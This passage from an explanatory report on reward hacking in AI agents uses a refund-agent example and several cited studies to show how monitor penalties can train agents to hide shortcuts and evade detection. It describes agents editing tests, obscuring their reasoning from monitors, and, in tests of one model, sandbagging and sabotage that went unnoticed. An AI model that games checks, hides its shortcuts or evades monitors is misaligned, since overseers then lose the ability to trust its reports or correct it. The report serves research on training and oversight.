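Now suppose the agent can also skip the check in a way that the monitor flags in only 5% of runs. Hiding the shortcut lowers the pass rate from 90% to 85%.

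| Method | Average reward | $L = 0$ | $L = 1$ | $L = 10$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verifies the customer | $0.6 - 0.02L$ | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.40 |
| Skips the check openly | $0.9 - 0.5L$ | 0.90 | 0.40 | −4.10 |
| Skips the check and conceals it | $0.85 - 0.05L$ | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.35 |

At $L = 1$ the penalty has made the open shortcut the worst method and the concealed one the best. Honest work earns more than a given shortcut when

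$$L > \frac{\text{shortcut's pass rate} - \text{honest pass rate}}{\text{shortcut's flag rate} - \text{honest flag rate}},$$

which for the concealed shortcut is $0.25/0.03$, or about 8.3. The concealed shortcut earns more than the open one as soon as $L$ is above 0.11. A developer who knew only about the open shortcut, worked out 0.625 and doubled it to be safe would therefore be training the agent to conceal. If the monitor flagged concealed shortcuts in only 2% of runs, as often as honest work, no penalty would be large enough.

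Very large penalties also make false alarms more harmful. The monitor has a 28% chance of wrongly flagging at least one of 16 honest attempts at a ticket. If 10 of the 16 succeed and none is flagged, DeepSeek's formula gives each failed run an advantage of −1.29. If the monitor wrongly flags one of the successes and $L$ is 8.3, that advantage becomes −0.05, because the flagged run lowers the group's average reward and raises its standard deviation. Training then hardly discourages failure in that group, but strongly discourages whatever the flagged run did.

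The example assumes that flags are independent of success and that the flag rates and pass rates stay fixed, although a real agent's behaviour keeps changing under the penalty. It also assumes that the agent sometimes tries the concealed shortcut. An agent that never does would learn to verify customers at any $L$ above 0.625. Experiments on how often models find shortcuts that a monitor misses have had mixed results.

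### Penalties that reduced shortcuts

The most favourable result comes from Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *HACKTRACE*. They had an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model solve programming problems in up to three rounds of writing code and running tests, and in one version it could edit the tests. Their monitor is a small classifier that reads the numbers the model computes internally while it writes. They trained it on 133,009 labelled trajectories of the same model. In reinforcement learning the reward was 1 for passing the visible tests, minus the monitor's score (between 0 and 1) times a weight $\lambda$. GPT-5.4 then judged which of the passing runs had cheated. One of their series of runs came out as follows:

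| Weight $\lambda$ | Cheating share of passing runs | Honest passes per attempt |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 81.6% | 8.2% |
| 0.5 | 81.3% | 9.5% |
| 1 | 29.8% | 23.1% |
| 10 | 2.7% | 27.4% |

The weak penalty had almost no effect, as the formula predicts. Honest attempts at these problems seldom passed, so a detected shortcut that kept half its reward still received more than an honest failure. The strong penalty more than tripled honest passes, and part of the gain remained on the hidden tests. Honest runs that also passed those tests rose from between 3% and 6% of attempts to 16% or 17%.

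GPT-5.4 had also labelled the monitor's training data, so the monitor and the final count could share mistakes. A human auditor, with help from a language model, agreed with 97% of 305 sampled labels. The rate of cheating was artificially high because the instructions told the model to make the tests pass by any means. When Jiang and colleagues made the tests read-only and removed that encouragement, the model cheated about 1% of the time.

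Jiang and colleagues also found that a monitor should learn from failed shortcuts as well as successful ones. An agent that tampers with a test and still fails has done what the developer wants to discourage. On problems with editable tests, monitors trained only on successful exploits mostly ranked attempted shortcuts as less suspicious than honest work on the same problem. A shop that trained its monitor only on cases of actual fraud might similarly fail to flag skipped checks, since most of them involve honest customers.

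*The Verification Horizon* describes a penalty used in training a larger coding agent, Qwen-Turbo. Alibaba's Qwen team had already closed many loopholes in the training environments, and this had changed which shortcuts worked. The agent passed 60.0% of runs overall, but only 41.5% of those where it tampered with the test machinery. It retrieved a finished solution in 4.3% of runs and passed 72.3% of those.

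The team therefore added a monitor that reads each run's commands, network requests, file edits and final code, and looks for listed patterns, such as opening the page where the original fix was published. A match reduces the reward. At intervals a reviewing agent reads a sample of new trajectories and adds any recurring shortcut to the list, which goes some way towards solving the problem of methods that nobody foresaw. The averages over three benchmarks were these:

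| | Without the monitor | With the monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Passes the tests, no flag | 40.2% | 60.5% |
| Passes the tests, flagged | 28.6% | 0.6% |
| Passes the tests, total | 68.8% | 61.1% |

The same monitor set the penalty and decided which passes counted as flagged, so a pass that used a shortcut not on its list would appear in the top row. Some of the 20-point gain in that row could therefore be concealment, and it isn't possible to tell how much from the published figures. The reviewing agent makes it less likely that concealment accounts for a large share of the gain.

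The bottom row, the sum of the other two, fell by almost 8 points. A company that compared the two versions by the share of tasks completed would choose the one trained without a monitor.

### Monitors that models learned to evade

In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) compared many ways of using a monitor. They trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, ten times for each design, in three settings. The model could overwrite the tests in a coding task, agree with a patient's wrong guess in medical chat, or pad short biographies with invented facts. It wrote no reasoning before answering, so the monitors could use only its answers and internal activity.

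In most runs on the coding task, a simple penalty from either a language-model judge or a classifier of internal activity did not stop the model from learning to hack, and it learned to do so in ways that the monitors scored as less suspicious.

Wong and colleagues also built artificial monitors by taking the correct labels and flipping a random 10%, 30% or 50% of them. The artificial monitors with 70% and 90% accuracy did as well as the realistic ones or better, even where the realistic ones had been at least as accurate before training. A real monitor misses some styles of hacking more often than others, and training pushes the agent towards those styles. Random errors make every style equally likely to be flagged, so the agent has no equivalent of the concealed shortcut in the refund example.

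For the 90% monitor, Wong and colleagues put the expected reward at 0.8 for hacking and about 1.25 for an honest attempt that succeeds 35% of the time. In this task working code earned 0.5 and passing the tests earned 3, so the figures match a penalty of 3:

$$0.5 + 3 - 0.9 \times 3 = 0.8, \qquad 0.5 + 0.35 \times 3 - 0.1 \times 3 = 1.25.$$

By the same arithmetic, hacking would again raise the agent's expected reward if the monitor's accuracy fell from 90% to below about 82.5%, a fairly small drop.

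Small or rare penalties did not stop hacking at all. In the strongest design, where the penalty grew with the monitor's score and could reach twice the reward for a correct answer, 40% of training runs collapsed and the model stopped solving problems. Screening is an alternative that discards flagged attempts instead of penalising them. It kept the model from learning to shift its internal activity away from what the classifier detected, but in some training runs the model still hacked in ways the classifier had missed from the start. Screening gave no benefit with the language-model judge.

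The refund example suggests why screening is not enough. If training keeps only runs that pass without a flag, it keeps 59% of honest runs, 45% of open shortcuts and 81% of concealed ones. In the earlier round-by-round model, the open shortcut would disappear, while the concealed one would grow from 1% to half of all attempts in about 15 rounds. Without monitoring, the open shortcut would take 11 rounds to grow that much.

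More capable judges lost less accuracy during training, although all the judges had looked about equally good beforehand. Easier problems reduced hacking even without a monitor, with 60% of runs hacking on the easy set and 100% on the hard one. This fits the formula, since an honest agent that succeeds more often leaves a smaller gap for the penalty to cover. Wong and colleagues combined a better judge, a lower flagging threshold and easier problems, and agreement with wrong guesses in medical chat fell to the level of a model trained without the loophole, with no loss of accuracy. The improved judge also suppressed invented facts in the biographies, but the improved classifier did little there.

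These results seem to contradict those of Jiang and colleagues. One likely reason is that Jiang and colleagues trained their monitors on the same model doing the same kind of task, while Wong and colleagues mostly used data from other tasks. When Wong and colleagues instead trained a classifier on hacks from their own earlier runs, it suppressed hacking well. Even so, in new runs the model's internal activity shifted away from what that classifier detected about as much as it had with the ordinary classifier. This is worrying because the shift happened while the classifier was still suppressing hacking.

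### Penalties and the reasoning text

Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and a monitor that reads this text may find a plan to cheat that the actions don't reveal. *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker, Huizinga and colleagues, 2025) warns against penalising such plans. As Wong and colleagues summarise the result, the penalty can fail to suppress the hacking while the model learns to obscure its reasoning. The hacking then continues, and the developer has less evidence of it.

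*Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (2026) reports that adding a reward from a reasoning monitor slowed the growth of hacking, but the model still learned to hack and to avoid detection. As a remedy, the paper tests an extra reward for reasoning that carries information about the final answer. With this reward, hacking faded during training on one set of tasks, never appeared on another, and persisted at a much lower rate on a third.

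A low reading from a monitor is hard to interpret. In *A Near-Zero Monitor Readout Is Not Evidence of Behavioral Control* (2026), runs that differed only in random seed ended with the same low reading, although the agents hacked little in some runs and almost all the time in others.

Penalising only the output avoids the most direct pressure on the reasoning, but the reasoning may still become less informative. Wong and colleagues cite evidence that such penalties can also lead to obscured reasoning. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) finds that models trained on faulty rewards often hacked without revealing it in their reasoning. The best detection score for any combination of model and task was 0.34 out of 1. Replacing a weak monitor, GPT-4.1 mini, with GPT-5.6 Luna improved the paper's two scores by only 0.09 and 0.12 on average, so most of the information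 the weak monitor lacked was not in the text.

Developers sometimes fail to keep the reasoning out of the reward. Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* discusses OpenAI's discovery that some of its graders had read the reasoning of models in training. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected grader was used for 1.5% of trajectories. The review adds that Anthropic had exposed reasoning in the same way in 8% of training episodes for three models.

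OpenAI concluded that accidentally grading the models' reasoning had probably done little harm. The graders' scores hardly depended on whether they had read the reasoning, and the models' monitorability, or how well a monitor can predict their behaviour, stayed fairly constant. Redwood Research mostly agreed, but pointed out that these measurements would miss a rare effect. If a model mentioned a troubling goal in one trajectory in 1,000, and only those trajectories lost reward, training might remove the mentions without changing the average. Redwood's review also suggests that other routes, such as training new models on the outputs of old ones, may matter more than the accidental grading.

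### Less readable reasoning in GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (December 2025) found that reinforcement learning at the scale then in use did not appear to reduce monitorability meaningfully. Its *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* (March 2026) treated models' poor control over their reasoning text as reassuring, because a model that can't shape this text can't easily hide things from someone who reads it.

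In September, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reported that Astra controls its reasoning text better than GPT-5.6 Sol and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. The trade outlet Forkast reports control scores of 16.1% for Sol and 60.9% for Astra. When OpenAI's testers told Astra to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform without detection and sometimes completed acts of sabotage unnoticed. OpenAI found no sign of hidden messages in the reasoning.

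The system card quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor* reports lower monitorability in the standard evaluations as well as in tests in which someone asks the model to hide. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the card's phrase "substantial decrease".

A company that relies on reading an agent's reasoning may lose that evidence even if nobody ever penalised the reasoning, and the loss matters more to the company than its cause. Fortune (2026) reports that Astra uses looped Transformers, an architecture that several safety experts fear other companies will copy and extend until models' reasoning is completely opaque. Those experts did not claim that the loops had necessarily made Astra harder to monitor.

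OpenAI also considers Astra better aligned than Sol. In a simulation on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour. If those flags depended partly on the reasoning text, some of the drop could be because Astra's reasoning contained less incriminating text, though OpenAI reports similar results from other evaluations. OpenAI released Astra with monitoring of all external use that involves tools, and says this monitoring requires significant computing power.

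OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes limited internal use of a model built for long tasks. Staff saw failures that none of the pre-release tests had covered. OpenAI paused access, used the failures to write new tests and train the model further, and added monitoring of whole trajectories before letting some staff use the model again.

### Permitting the shortcut during training

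Some developers respond to known shortcuts by allowing them during training. In inoculation prompting, the developer adds a sentence to the training instructions that permits or even requests the unwanted behaviour, then removes it when people use the model. For example, a refund agent's training instructions might say "in this simulation, identity checks are optional". An agent that skipped the check would then be following its instructions, so training would be less likely to turn it into an agent that breaks rules.

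Anthropic tested inoculation in its November 2025 study of emergent misalignment. According to *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026), inoculation reduced the wider misbehaviour by 75% to 90%, and Anthropic began to use it in training Claude. Anthropic also tried ordinary safety training on chat-style conversations, which brought misbehaviour to zero on chat-style tests but left up to 70% of it on some tests where the model acted as an agent.

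Inoculation does not remove the behaviour, and Dubiński and colleagues studied when it returns. They fine-tuned models on examples of bad behaviour with an inoculating sentence attached, then tested them with other instructions. In one experiment, the examples taught GPT-4.1 to answer as Adolf Hitler when a question asked for a certain answer format. Asked for its name in that format with empty instructions, the model claimed to be Hitler in 31% of replies after ordinary fine-tuning and almost never after inoculation. When the instructions included the inoculating sentence, the inoculated model did so in close to 100% of replies. Instructions that resembled the sentence also brought the behaviour back in some models, as did an instruction with the opposite meaning. With a differently worded inoculation, only sentences very close to it brought the behaviour back.

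The same could happen to the refund agent if a shop's instructions included "identity checks are never optional", because nearly the same words accompanied skipped checks in training. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) suggests a way to look for such sentences in advance. Instructions bring the behaviour back more strongly when they put the model into an internal state close to the one the inoculating sentence produces, and the similarity of these states predicts the effect better than similarity of wording does.

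Dubiński and colleagues used fine-tuning on fixed examples, not reinforcement learning, and the problem shrank as their setup became more like Anthropic's. They trained GPT-4.1 on deliberately wrong answers to trivia questions, then asked it unrelated questions. When given the inoculating sentence, it gave misaligned answers 21.6% of the time if another model had written the training examples and 11.6% if it had written them itself. When GPT-4.1 had written the examples, sentences that only resembled the inoculating one had no effect. DeepSeek-V3.1's rate was 3.1% after training on examples that included reasoning and 18.4% after training on examples written without it.

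Anthropic measured a large reduction in misconduct beyond the trained shortcut, but the argument about metrics does not depend on that wider misconduct. Inoculation permits the shortcut during training, so for the shortcut itself, the question is whether the agent will verify customers, which training never rewarded, once that permission is removed.

### One monitor for both jobs, or two

A company that has built a monitor for training will want to use it on live conversations too. Suppose the shop trained its refund agent with $L = 1$, so the agent now skips the check and hides that it did, and the agent handles 1,000 refund conversations a day. Suppose the shop also has a held-out monitor (one that never influenced training) that flags half of all skipped checks, concealed or not, and 2% of honest conversations.

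| Agent | Daily flags from the training monitor | Daily flags from the held-out monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Skips the check openly | 500 | 500 |
| Skips the check and conceals it | 50 | 500 |
| Verifies the customer | 20 | 20 |

If the shop had only the training monitor, it would see flags fall from 500 to 50 and conclude that the penalty had removed 90% of the skipped checks, when it had removed none. The 50 flags are still more than an honest agent would produce, but the shop has no honest agent to compare with. Although the penalty depended on the agent's method, training again selected shortcuts that go undetected in use, because the shop relies on the same monitor for both.

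The best evidence that a held-out monitor can do better comes from another experiment by Jiang and colleagues. They based the penalty on a simple text classifier, which scores code by the words in it. At first, the classifier was right 96% of the time when comparing a shortcut with an honest solution. By step 240 it was right only 14% of the time, so it usually rated the honest solution as more suspicious. Cheating was back to 46% of passing runs. The monitor that reads internal activity was not used in this training, and it flagged 96% of the shortcuts.

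Wong and colleagues, however, found that the accuracy of the judge that set the penalty fell by 43% over three training runs. The accuracy of three other language models that had never influenced training fell by 34%, 33% and 30% on the same responses. The uncertainty in these figures is wide, but a model that had learned to get past one judge had also learned most of what it needed to get past the others.

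Much of the difference is probably due to the evidence the monitors used. Wong and colleagues' judges were all language models that read the same text under the same instructions, and the studies of coinciding errors found that different language models tend to make the same mistakes. In the experiment by Jiang and colleagues, the penalty was based on words, while the held-out monitor used internal activity. Keeping a second monitor out of training is therefore not enough if it relies on the same evidence as the first. If a language model reads the refund agent's messages during training, the shop should check live conversations against the identity tool's log, which the agent's wording cannot alter.

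The held-out monitor, like the shop's other held-out signals, also has to stay out of the reward. Even if the shop only retrains until the monitor stops flagging problems, it is selecting agents by the monitor, though much more weakly than a penalty would. When the monitor flags a skipped check, it is better to close the loophole, for instance with a refund tool that can't pay without a confirmed code. Wong and colleagues likewise advise that monitoring cannot replace careful design of the training environment. Closing the loophole removes the shortcut from both training and use, and the monitor stays reliable for detecting later shortcuts.
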